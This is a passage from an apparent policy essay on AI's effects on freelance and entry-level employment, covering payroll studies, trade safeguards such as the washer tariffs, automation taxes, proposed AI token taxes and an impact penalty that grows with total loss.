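If the two things were unrelated, about half the categories would still fit by chance, so the pattern is real but weak. It is clearest in content writing, where posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts in general over two years. Posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace.

Freelancers who still find work may also benefit less from their experience. UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper in which Siddiq and Zhang found that Upwork clients now give more weight to price and less to experience where AI can do much of the work. A translator with a twenty-year record can therefore win fewer jobs than before even though her record is just as good.

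*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that freelance platforms respond unusually quickly to new technology because they have high turnover and little regulation. Employers with permanent staff may respond more slowly or differently.

### Young people on the payroll

The best-known evidence on employees comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

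Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022. In the three least exposed groups it rose by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace they would also have reached 110% of their starting level, but they reached only 89%, and

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19$$

This is the source of the study's headline figure of 19%. The gap was 15% by the same measure in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which is evidence against any cause that would affect everyone in those occupations.

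Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. Base pay hardly changed, so the loss to young people was in employment.

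Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. They tested other explanations by holding various features of each occupation constant, and the table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changed. The standard error roughly indicates how far chance alone could move each estimate.

| Held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
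| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Education makes by far the largest difference. If graduates have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and lectures, so a degree may be a sign of exposure to AI. Holding education constant would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

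The exposed occupations had also seen unusual changes before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed jobs, they gained about 13 points early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier boom, which was over by November 2022. A return to normal doesn't explain the other 17 points, or why the decline continued for more than three years.

A more serious doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the true gap could easily be zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and disagree mainly about education, health and public administration. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) used government employment records and also found fewer early-career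 hires in the most exposed industries, though it saw some signs that the trend shifted around the start of the pandemic. Together, these sources are good evidence that young people's prospects worsened in exposed office work, but much weaker evidence for a national figure of 19%.

### Or was it remote work?

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, instead blame working from home, which changed office work at about the same time. A junior employee who works from home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly, so a firm gains less from training one. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

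On its own, exposure to AI predicts the fall in junior hiring about as well as exposure to remote work does. On either measure, moving from an occupation with well below average exposure to one with well above average exposure lowers the junior share of new hires by around 5 percentage points. When both measures are included in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero. Compared with construction carpenters, an estimated one in twenty new hires for financial analyst jobs has switched from junior to senior.

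The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to mostly the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and janitors near the bottom, and across all occupations the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. The most informative jobs are the exceptions, such as bank tellers, who are exposed to AI but can't work from home, and family therapists, who can work from home but are less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among jobs people can't do from home, young workers still fared worse in the more exposed ones. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could on payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. They suspect the results disagree because the datasets differ.

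The two teams also measured different things. ADP records show how many young people a firm employs, but only at firms that use ADP, most of them fairly large. Lambert and Schindler's hiring records come from people's résumés and cover four countries, but the main outcome is the junior *share* of hires. If a firm hires 50 juniors and 50 seniors one year and 50 juniors and 60 seniors the next, the junior share falls from 50% to 45% even though the firm hired as many juniors as before. Fortune (2026) reports that entry-level hiring did fall, by 14% to 29% depending on the country, while senior hiring rose by 5% to 21%.

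Other economists have also questioned the role of AI. David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, 2026). Joshua Mask's working paper finds no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026). Jed Kolko called the research so far "collectively inconclusive" (6abc, *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*). Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, because they cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

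### What unemployment figures leave out

The unemployment rate for recent US graduates, which was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026 according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), is not clear evidence that AI is destroying entry-level work. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* shows that graduates' position relative to other workers had been getting worse for years before many firms used generative AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI.

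This is decent evidence against a sudden, AI-driven wave of unemployment, but it is a poor measure of devaluation, because someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed. In the ADP data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9% overall, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. *The Capability Transfer* also reports that 42% of recent graduates were underemployed, which usually means working in a job that doesn't need a degree.

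### Why no estimate reaches a single seller

Even if the economists came to agree that AI had caused a gap of 18 points, they couldn't say how much of it came from any one company's software.

These studies give every customer-service job the same exposure score, whichever AI product the employer uses and even if it uses none. ADP also hides the names of its clients, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check which firms had adopted AI. They could only compare states, and found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use the AI model Claude most.

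Even studies that identify which firms use AI can mismeasure its effect on jobs, because competition can shift job losses to firms that don't use it. Suppose one publisher starts using AI, cuts its prices and hires two editors, while a rival that doesn't use AI loses sales and lays off three translators. Comparing the two would suggest that AI creates jobs, because the three lost jobs are counted at the firm that doesn't use it.

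A single system's contribution can also be too small to detect. If a thousand AI systems had contributed equally to a gap of 18 points, each would account for 0.018 points. The standard error on the estimate is 3.6 points, or 200 times as much. Even a very good study would need a sample far larger than the American workforce to detect one system's effect. And since firms mostly hired fewer people instead of dismissing them, it is often impossible to identify who lost out, because nobody knows who would have got a job that was never advertised.

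Each comparison group stands in for a world without AI, so the researchers are trying to estimate the joint impact of all AI systems. One seller's marginal impact could still be zero, as with the ten interchangeable translation services, and even perfect data wouldn't provide a rule for dividing the total among sellers.

The estimates also arrive late. Payroll records reach researchers within a couple of months, but a gap has to grow before anyone can distinguish it from noise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their estimates in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to 6abc, they have since widened the period in which AI may have begun to matter, from 2022 to as late as 2024. Government surveys take longer, and the August 2026 update's comparison with the American Community Survey stops at 2024. By the time the estimates appear, operators have several times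 replaced the AI systems that displaced the first workers.

An impact penalty requires a number for each act when the agent is deciding what to do. A regulator basing that number on this research would have to use an old estimate and expect to revise it. They would also have to choose between a gap of 18 points and one of 8, depending on what economists think a university degree measures.

### From lost work to lost options

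Lambert and Schindler describe early-career jobs as the main way workers build skills, so a young person who misses out on a first job loses a year's pay and may also find better jobs closed to them later. Freelancers can lose options even while they keep working. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that falling demand pushes them to rely on AI to finish jobs quickly, which leaves less time to learn a craft in depth and so makes their work easier to replace. *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, which draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, describes a related problem called the *adoption bind*, in which freelancers use the same tools that their clients could use instead of hiring them.

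Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues take this idea much further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper. They argue that people could lose influence over their whole society through many small, reasonable decisions to use AI, even if no AI system breaks the rules or tries to seize power.

Their argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, so workers can bargain or strike. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep the public fairly content. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, those who run institutions can replace people at each step, and those who don't will lose out to competitors. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Losses in one area also weaken people's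 defences in others, since companies that grow rich from AI can spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

As in the translation market, the loss here is a joint impact on people's options, including the option of changing the rules. This loss is far beyond anything the labour-market studies have measured. Total employment in the ADP data is still rising, and a translator with no clients has the same vote as before. The argument is a prediction about what happens if AI replaces most human work, which it has not done as of 2026.

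Expert opinion offers only limited support. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts put the chance that inequality and unemployment caused by AI would do catastrophic harm by 2030 at more than 10%, even with practical safeguards in place. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and an ordinary recession can cost more.

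### Would people really lose control?

Economists usually object that technology creates work as well as destroying it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that earlier changes, such as the spread of computers, eventually brought strong growth in jobs and wages. There are early signs of new work on Upwork, where Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets about 52% higher than comparable ones. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. If so, today's studies would count the losses but miss most of the gains.

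This objection is strong as long as people remain better than AI at some of the new tasks. Computers couldn't do most of the jobs that computers created. An AI system that learns new tasks faster than people do could take the new jobs as well, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about this case in particular. Current data don't show whether it will happen.

Cheaper goods could partly make up for lower wages. Suppose a translator earns 3,000 a month and spends 1,000 on rent and 2,000 on everything else. If her income halves, she has 500 left after rent, so everything else would have to become 75% cheaper for her to live as before. AI may make software and books that much cheaper, but probably not food or heating, and it can't make more land to build on. Even if prices did fall that far, she would still have less bargaining power than before.

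Governments could also tax the gains from AI and share them out. Pensioners already live on transfers and have plenty of political influence, so people can keep their power after they stop working. But pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions and hope to draw one themselves. If nearly everyone depended on transfers, the payments would continue only as long as whoever controlled the money agreed to make them.

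The case for redistribution therefore rests on people keeping political control, and there are good reasons to think they might. They can still vote, and they can see the change coming while the economy still depends on their work, so they could use that time to write protections into law that would be hard to undo. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't, so the pressure to give way grows as the stakes rise. Both sides can point to history. Workers often won rights when employers and armies needed them, but many countries have also extended rights to people with little economic power and kept them in place.

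## Import surges: a law that acts on the total without finding fault

Labour economists can estimate the combined effect of AI systems but not the effect of any one of them. Trade law has a rule for losses that many sellers cause together. When imports of a product surge and seriously hurt the domestic firms that make it, a government may impose a *safeguard*, a temporary tariff or quota on that product. The government doesn't have to show that any foreign seller broke a rule, or how much of the harm each seller caused.

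### Unfair prices and ordinary surges

Governments also use *anti-dumping duties*, which do depend on a kind of fault. A company dumps a product when it exports it at less than fair value, usually meaning below its home price. A *countervailing duty* offsets a foreign government's subsidies. Both kinds of duty apply to imports from particular countries.

Sellers can get around such duties by moving production to another country. *Large Residential Washers* (2017), a report by the US International Trade Commission, describes one case. In February 2013 the United States put anti-dumping duties on large washers from South Korea and Mexico. LG and Samsung, which made nearly all of these imports, moved production for American buyers to China. American producers gained market share in 2013 and 2014, then lost some in 2015 once the move was complete. In February 2017 the United States put a duty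 on Chinese washers too, but by the end of March the two companies had moved almost all of this production to Thailand and Vietnam.

Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020), in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy*, found that American washer prices fell or barely moved after these duties. A rule aimed at one of the ten interchangeable translation services would fail in much the same way, because that service's customers would switch to the other nine. A safeguard is harder to avoid because it normally applies to a product wherever it comes from.

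### From surge to tariff

The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* sets the conditions for members of the World Trade Organization:

1. **Increased imports.** Imports must have risen, either in absolute terms or relative to domestic production.
2. **Serious injury.** Officials must find "a significant overall impairment" in the position of the domestic industry, or show that one is clearly imminent. They look at the producers as a whole, including their sales, output, profits and employment.
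3. **Cause.** Objective evidence must connect the injury to the imports. If something else is hurting the industry at the same time, officials may not blame imports for that part.
4. **A limited measure.** The government may restrict imports only as far as necessary to prevent or repair the injury and help the industry adjust. A quota normally can't go below average imports over the last three representative years.
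5. **An end date.** The measure can last four years, or up to eight if it is still necessary and the industry is adjusting. If it lasts more than a year, the government has to loosen it at regular intervals.
6. **Compensation.** The government must try to give the exporting countries trade concessions worth about as much as what they lose. If they can't agree within 30 days, the exporters may withdraw equivalent concessions of their own. They have to wait three years to do so if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules.

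The sixth step makes sense because a country that restrains exporters who were competing fairly owes something in return. Under a safeguard, compensation goes to the newcomers' side, whereas the owners of the bridge that replaced Harvard's ferry, who were the newcomers, compensated the established business.

The minimum quota in the fourth step is a kind of baseline, and it allows much deeper cuts after sudden growth than after gradual growth. Suppose AI services do 400, 500 and 600 of a market's 1,000 translation jobs in three successive years. Under a similar rule, the minimum quota would normally be 500. If they do 0, 100 and 800 instead, the quota could be as low as 300, which would take away more than half of their latest year's work.

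The agreement also deals with sellers who are each too small to matter. It exempts a developing country's exports if they make up no more than 3% of imports, but only while all such small suppliers together account for no more than 9%. Three countries with 2.5% each would be exempt. If a fourth with the same share joined them, the total would be 10% and all four would lose the exemption. An impact tolerance applied job by job has no such limit on the total.

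If waiting for a full investigation would do damage that is hard to repair, a government may act on preliminary evidence for up to 200 days. It should do so by raising tariffs, and it must refund the added duties if the investigation doesn't confirm the injury.

### Which causes count together

Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974 governs safeguards in the United States. The U.S. International Trade Commission investigates and recommends a remedy, but the President decides whether to grant one, as the commission noted when it announced its vote on washers (USITC, 2017).

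Imports must be a *substantial cause* of the injury, meaning one that is important and no less important than any other cause. Suppose that in a recession, imports account for 40% of an industry's losses, a slump in house building for 35% and more expensive credit for 25%. The industry can get relief because imports are the largest cause. The other two causes total 60%, but the statute forbids the commission from combining the causes of falling demand in a recession into one. The commission does normally count imports from different countries as one cause. The result depends partly on which causes the law adds together.

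For several countries with U.S. free-trade agreements, including South Korea, the commission also had to consider each country's washers separately. It found that none of these countries was by itself a substantial cause of the injury, and recommended exempting them all. If every supplier had such an agreement, a test like this could exempt all of them without reducing the injury.

### An injured industry that was hiring

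Whirlpool, the American manufacturer, asked for a safeguard on washers in June 2017. Imports had nearly doubled between 2012 and 2016. The commission compared the prices of imported and American washers of the same type in 92 quarterly comparisons, and the imports were cheaper in 70 of them, by an average of 14.2%.

LG and Samsung replied that shoppers preferred their brands and features. The commission found the machines comparable, partly because retailers rated American washers as equal or better on most points other than price. It also noted that American producers' prices had fallen even though demand was growing and costs were rising. Whirlpool had announced price increases in 2012 and 2014 but withdrawn them. The commission concluded that cheap imports were the only explanation for the falling prices, and in October 2017 all four commissioners voted for Whirlpool.

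The injury they found was financial. The industry's operating losses had grown, and it had cut investment and research. But it employed more people in 2016 than in 2012, no plant had closed, and its market share was about the same. American law lists significant unemployment as one factor to consider in deciding whether there is injury, but doesn't require it.

The Korean companies also argued that Whirlpool and General Electric offset their washer losses with profits on matching dryers. The commission answered that the statute allowed it to consider only the industry that makes washers, and that profits on dryers couldn't explain why losses on washers kept growing. The second answer is stronger. Under the first, the size of an injury depends on where officials draw the industry's boundary.

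### What buyers paid

The commissioners recommended a *tariff-rate quota*, which charges a higher tariff once imports pass a set quantity. They proposed a 50% tariff on washers beyond the first 1.2 million each year, falling by five percentage points a year for three years. Two of them also wanted a 20% tariff on the first 1.2 million. President Trump chose roughly this stricter version in early 2018. The tariff on each additional washer then depended on how many washers all importers combined had already brought in that year.

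The price of washers rose by nearly 12%. *The spillover effects of trade wars* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of research by Flaaen and his co-authors, reports an increase of about $86 on the median washer. Dryers, which had no new tariff, went up by about $92. Shops tend to charge about the same for a washer and its matching dryer, so sellers spread the increase over both. This gives some support to the Korean companies' argument that prices for the two machines are linked, but these figures are shop prices, and the commission looked at what retailers paid their suppliers.

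American manufacturers raised their prices too. Altogether, buyers paid just over $1.5 billion more a year, while the government collected about $82 million from the tariffs. Flaaen and colleagues estimate that the tariffs created about 1,800 jobs, at a cost to consumers of around $815,000 per job each year.

That figure is damning for a policy meant to create jobs, although some of the $1.5 billion went to the American producers whom the safeguard was supposed to help. It may even be too low, because most of the new jobs came from foreign companies moving work to the United States, and they might have built at least one of their factories without the tariff. According to the commission's own report, LG announced its Tennessee factory in February 2017, before Whirlpool filed its petition. Samsung announced one in South Carolina that June. The companies may have expected trouble over imports,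 however.

In December 2020 the commission found that the safeguard was still necessary and that the industry was adjusting (USITC, *Large Residential Washers*, 2020). The President extended the safeguard for two years, and it expired in February 2023.

### Paying workers instead

Helping workers directly can cost much less than a tariff. Paying 1,800 people $80,000 a year each would cost $144 million a year, less than a tenth of what washer and dryer buyers paid extra because of the tariff.

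*Trade adjustment assistance*, a programme that Congress created in 1962, takes this approach. It offers retraining and longer income support to people who lose their jobs because of imports. Taxpayers fund it, and buyers keep the lower prices. Its test of cause is easier to meet than a safeguard's, because imports must have contributed importantly to the layoffs but don't have to be the largest cause. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

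The evidence on whether the programme works is mixed. The research firm Mathematica evaluated it for the Labor Department in 2012 and found that participants still earned less than similar unemployed workers in the fourth year after losing their jobs. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Some officials approve more applications than others, and Hyman used the near-random assignment of cases among them to estimate the effect of approval. This method guards better than Mathematica's against the possibility that people who join the programme had worse prospects to begin with.

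The programme would miss many of the people who lose out to AI, because it covers only workers who have lost a job. Young people in the payroll studies mostly lost out because firms hired fewer of them, and a freelance translator whose clients stop calling hasn't been laid off. Retraining also works only if AI remains unable to do the new job for long enough to make the effort worthwhile.

### Where a safeguard does better than a penalty

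A safeguard is designed to respond to total imports. A thousand small shipments count as much as one large shipment of the same total size, and it doesn't matter whether another exporter would have replaced any one of them. Below the trigger, a foreign company can enter the market, undercut everyone and grow without having to justify its prices, just as a new bakery can.

Once a safeguard applies, each seller's obligation is also clear. An importer pays the tariff on the washers it brings in and stops paying when it stops importing. Nobody has to divide the injury into shares, as the warehouse method RECON does, or charge a seller that has already left the market.

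The law's main weakness is that it acts late. The washer industry as a whole had been losing money since at least 2012, and the tariff came in 2018. Part of that delay came from trying anti-dumping duties first, but a rule that waits for serious injury will always let some injury happen. The agreement does allow action against a threat of serious injury, if officials rely on facts rather than "allegation, conjecture or remote possibility". Delay may do more lasting harm in translation than in manufacturing, because a factory that has lost sales can often restart an idle production line, but translators who have left for other work may not come back.

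Safeguards also invite lobbying. Whirlpool stood to gain a lot from the tariff, while a household that bought a washer and dryer paid about $180 more and probably never heard of the case. Public hearings and a published report make it harder to hide a weak claim, but the final decision is political. With AI services the imbalance might be reversed, because the sellers could be a few very large companies and the people they displace could be thousands of freelancers with no one to file a petition for them.

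### A trigger for AI services

Existing safeguard law wouldn't cover AI translation, because the agreement applies to imported goods and translation is a service. For services, UNCTAD's *Safeguard Measures*, an older training course from the United Nations trade body, describes only a mandate to negotiate safeguard rules. Also, a French publisher that hires a French agency to run the software may not be importing anything.

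The US Senate report on the 1974 Act lists changes in technology and competition from domestic substitutes among the possible causes of injury other than imports. If one of these matters more than imports, the commission has to refuse relief, so evidence that software had displaced the translators would count against them under Section 201. A trigger for AI would have to make that displacement the reason for relief, and lawmakers would have to define at least four things.

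The first is the industry. If it means every business that sells translations, it includes agencies that use AI, and their profits could hide the translators' losses. Firms and workers also fared differently in the washer case, where the firms lost money while employment grew. An AI trigger would need to protect people who do a certain kind of work, whoever employs them, and the law would have to specify whether someone who corrects machine output still counts as a translator.

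Volume is harder to measure for translation than for washers. Customs officers can count washers, but a count of translated words would include a great many menus and messages that nobody would have paid a human to translate. The share of paid translation done by AI would be a closer measure of the loss, but officials would have to rely on buyers or sellers to report it, and many translators use AI themselves.

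Injury would have to mean more than unemployment. Officials could track what translators earn from translating, how many hours of work they get and how many students enter the trade. They would also have to decide how far these measures must fall to count as serious injury rather than an ordinary bad year. If they require too small a fall, every improvement in software could set off the trigger, but if they require too large a one, the profession may be gone by the time anyone acts.

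Parties would probably litigate causation more than any other question. Publishers may buy fewer translations partly because readers buy fewer books, and a fair rule would exclude that part of the loss, as trade law does. But a very small difference could decide a case under the American requirement that imports be at least as important as any other cause. In the payroll study of young American workers, holding education constant reduced the employment gap from 17.9 percentage points to 9.1. If AI caused all of the remaining 9.1 points and education caused the other 8.8, AI would be the larger cause by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. Under a looser test, like the one for trade adjustment assistance, the decision would not depend entirely on that difference.

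Even with all four defined, temporary relief may not suit the problem. A safeguard is meant to give an industry time to become competitive, and Whirlpool could use that time to design better washers. For translators, the competing software would probably be cheaper and better by the time the protection ended. A few years' delay could still help people near retirement or students who haven't chosen a career, but it wouldn't restore the skill's market value.

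## Automation taxes: a price per act set from the total

Unlike a safeguard, which acts late, a tax could start small and rise with the loss. But many economists would object to the tax because they don't consider a loss wasteful if it comes only from lower prices.

### When a loss through prices is wasteful

A *pecuniary externality* is an effect on other people that works only through prices. If AI competition cuts the fee for a translation from 100 to 60, a translator who still gets the job loses 40 and her client saves 40. A factory's smoke is different, since nobody gains the health that the neighbours lose. A tax that pushed the fee back up to 100 might be fairer to the translator, but it would create no new value and would deter clients who value a translation at 80.

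This reasoning assumes *complete markets*, in which people can insure against anything that might happen and borrow against anything they will earn. The translator could then have insured against translation software when she chose her career, but nobody sells that insurance. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when such markets are missing, effects through prices generally make the economy less efficient. In 2018 Eduardo Dávila and Anton Korinek described two ways this can happen. A price change can take money from people when they need it most, or it can lower the value of something they borrow against, such as a taxi medallion.

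As an example of bad timing, suppose a translator needs two years to retrain and will then earn well again. She would give up 130 in two years to have 100 now, but no bank will lend to her. Her client has savings and values money equally now and later. If the client paid her 100 more now and 115 less in two years, both would be better off. They can't make this deal because she may be working for someone else by then. A government can get part of the same result by slowing automation, which keeps her pay up while she can't borrow.

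### Small taxes that fade away

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) model this problem. When firms automate an occupation, its wages fall. Workers get only occasional chances to move to another occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining while they move, and permanently lose some productivity. Firms weigh early profits against later ones at the market interest rate and ignore how badly displaced workers need money in the early years. In the simple version of the model, a tax on automation, combined with measures that influence how workers change jobs, makes displaced workers better off without making the others worse off.

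With numbers fitted to the US economy, the best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. The tax slows automation, which takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, but an earlier draft by Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4%, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure.

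*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) starts from inequality instead. In its model, the government can see what people earn but not their type of work or their hours. If it supports low earners generously, a well-paid engineer can qualify by working less. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between engineers and routine workers, which gives engineers less reason to do this, so the government can afford more support.

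People in this model choose an occupation once, before they start work, so older routine workers cannot switch. In the paper's 2020 revision, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. It falls to zero once those workers have retired, because younger people could have chosen a different occupation. This plan would be hard to keep to, because every later government would be tempted to bring the tax back for the routine workers of its time.

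In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning derived tax formulas that require few assumptions beyond evidence on how a technology changes different people's incomes. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, they calculated a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, and a tax of no more than 0.11% on trade. They also found that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

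All three models support slowing automation a little. None supports a tax high enough to make a company turn away most of its customers.

### Firms that lose one another's customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a reason for a much larger tax. Displaced workers are also customers, and a firm that lays them off loses only some of the sales they used to provide, while its rivals lose the rest.

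This example uses the paper's illustrative proportions, scaled to a wage of 100. AI does a task for 30, so automating it saves 70. Workers spend half their income in the industry, and a displaced worker makes up only 30% of her lost pay elsewhere, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If there are ten equal firms, the one that automates loses 3.5 of this and its rivals lose 31.5. Fitting AI into the work adds a cost that rises steadily from zero for the easiest task to 100 for the hardest.

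Let $s$ be the saving per task, $\ell$ the industry's lost sales, $N$ the number of firms and $k$ the cost of fitting AI to the hardest task. The share of tasks that firms automate when each decides alone, the share that would maximise their combined profits, and the tax that closes the gap are

$$\alpha_{\text{alone}}=\frac{s-\ell/N}{k}=66.5\%,\qquad \alpha_{\text{together}}=\frac{s-\ell}{k}=35\%,\qquad \tau=\ell\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)=31.5$$

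Each firm would earn more if all ten stopped automating at 35% of their tasks, but none gains by stopping first. If five of them made a pact and kept it, those five would still automate 52.5% of their tasks, because firms outside the pact would bear half the lost sales. A tax on profits doesn't change how much a firm automates, since it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm decides. A universal basic income doesn't either, though it leaves people better off. Wage insurance for displaced workers helps, because they keep spending. If displaced workers moved into better-paid work, industry sales would grow and the right policy would be a subsidy for automation.

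The tax in this example is nearly a third of the wage, so the assumptions behind it deserve scrutiny. In the basic model, firms produce the same amount whether or not they automate, so the lost spending lowers prices and the remaining customers get more for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure incomes in money, and acknowledge that this understates what people gain when AI also raises output. The basic model also assumes that the firms' owners spend nothing in the industry, and the gap narrows if they do. The paper describes a vulnerability that large-scale displacement could expose but that is not yet visible in the data.

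A tax based on lost sales would also do little to help a small profession. A publisher that drops a few dozen translators loses almost none of its readers, so the tax would be close to zero even if those translators lost everything they had built up.

### The case against the tax

The oldest objection to a robot tax comes from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. A government that needs revenue should tax what people earn and buy, but not the goods that firms use to make other goods, such as robots, because taxing those makes production wasteful. Rebelo and colleagues explain that the theorem holds only if a government has enough separate taxes to affect every price, including different taxes on different kinds of worker with the same income. No government has those, so Rebelo and colleagues' own best robot tax isn't zero at first. But because of the theorem, anyone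 who wants the tax to last still has to justify it.

Workers might not want an automation tax. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* finds that the best policy for American workers alone would lower taxes on capital during the transition. But workers gain only 0.7% under that policy, while entrepreneurs gain 21.6%.

Supporters often say that governments will need the money. Bill Gates has argued for years that taxes on robots should replace the taxes paid by the workers they displace. In the model by Rebelo and colleagues, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, replies in effect that actual tax systems work differently. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and the law taxes capital more lightly, so the economy could grow while revenue shrank.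 That worry seems fair, but raising taxes on profits and capital gains would address it just as well as a tax on automation.

### What lawmakers have proposed

Ramzanali's catalogue includes several taxes on employers, such as a *layoff tax* and a surcharge for each displaced worker. These would miss freelancers and graduates who were never hired. Taxes on AI companies avoid this problem. Some are on revenue, and others are on *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, as Representative Greg Casar points out in The American Prospect.

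Rep. Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced a bill on 7 August 2026 that comes close to setting a price per act from a total. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever tax is higher. The rates are 2% and 3% while unemployment is at or below 5%, and rise with unemployment above that level, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Casar said in an interview reposted by TaxProf Blog that the revenue measure is meant to stop companies from redefining a token. The money would pay for jobs in fields such as construction and child care. The sponsors also want to cancel out a tax break that they say companies get for automating a job, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

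The tax would rise for every large AI company, and nobody would have to show which company displaced which workers. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the bill uses the U-4 unemployment rate, which includes people who have given up looking for work. Even that rate misses much of the devaluation. The tax would also rise in an ordinary recession, even if AI had displaced nobody. Any increase would apply equally to a model that translates novels and one that checks for tumours.

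Other plans use unemployment as a trigger. In February, Senator Brian Schatz was preparing a bill that would start an automatic government response if the unemployment rate stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, along with a separate tax on AI revenue, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a tax on AI use and a 50% tax on excess profits. These proposals all come from the Democratic side of a divided debate, and none is law.

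### Letting the penalty grow with the loss

The same idea can repair the impact penalty. In the example with one AI service and 1,000 translation jobs, each job lowers the translators' attainable value by 0.05 and earns the service 1. With a fixed $\lambda$, the service took every job or none. Now let $\lambda$ equal the loss so far. The charge for the $n$th job is

$$c_n=\underbrace{0.05\,(n-1)}_{\text{loss so far}}\times 0.05=0.0025\,(n-1)$$

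The charge is zero for the first job, 0.25 for the 101st and 1 for the 401st, which is all that job would earn. The service therefore stops after 400 jobs, when the translators have lost 20 instead of 50. A designer who finds this too strict or too lenient can multiply the charge by a weight $\kappa$, and the outcome now changes gradually with $\kappa$.

| Weight $\kappa$ | Jobs taken | Translators' loss |
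|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 40 |
| 1 | 400 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 |

For a single seller, this amounts to a penalty on the square of the total loss, which a designer could have written down directly. With ten sellers who do 100 jobs each, the result depends on whether their designers share an account. If each designer keeps a separate account, each account records a loss of only 5. The charge on each seller's last job is then only about 0.25, so none of them stops, and the translators lose 50. With one shared account, the charge reaches 1 after 400 jobs in total, whoever did them.

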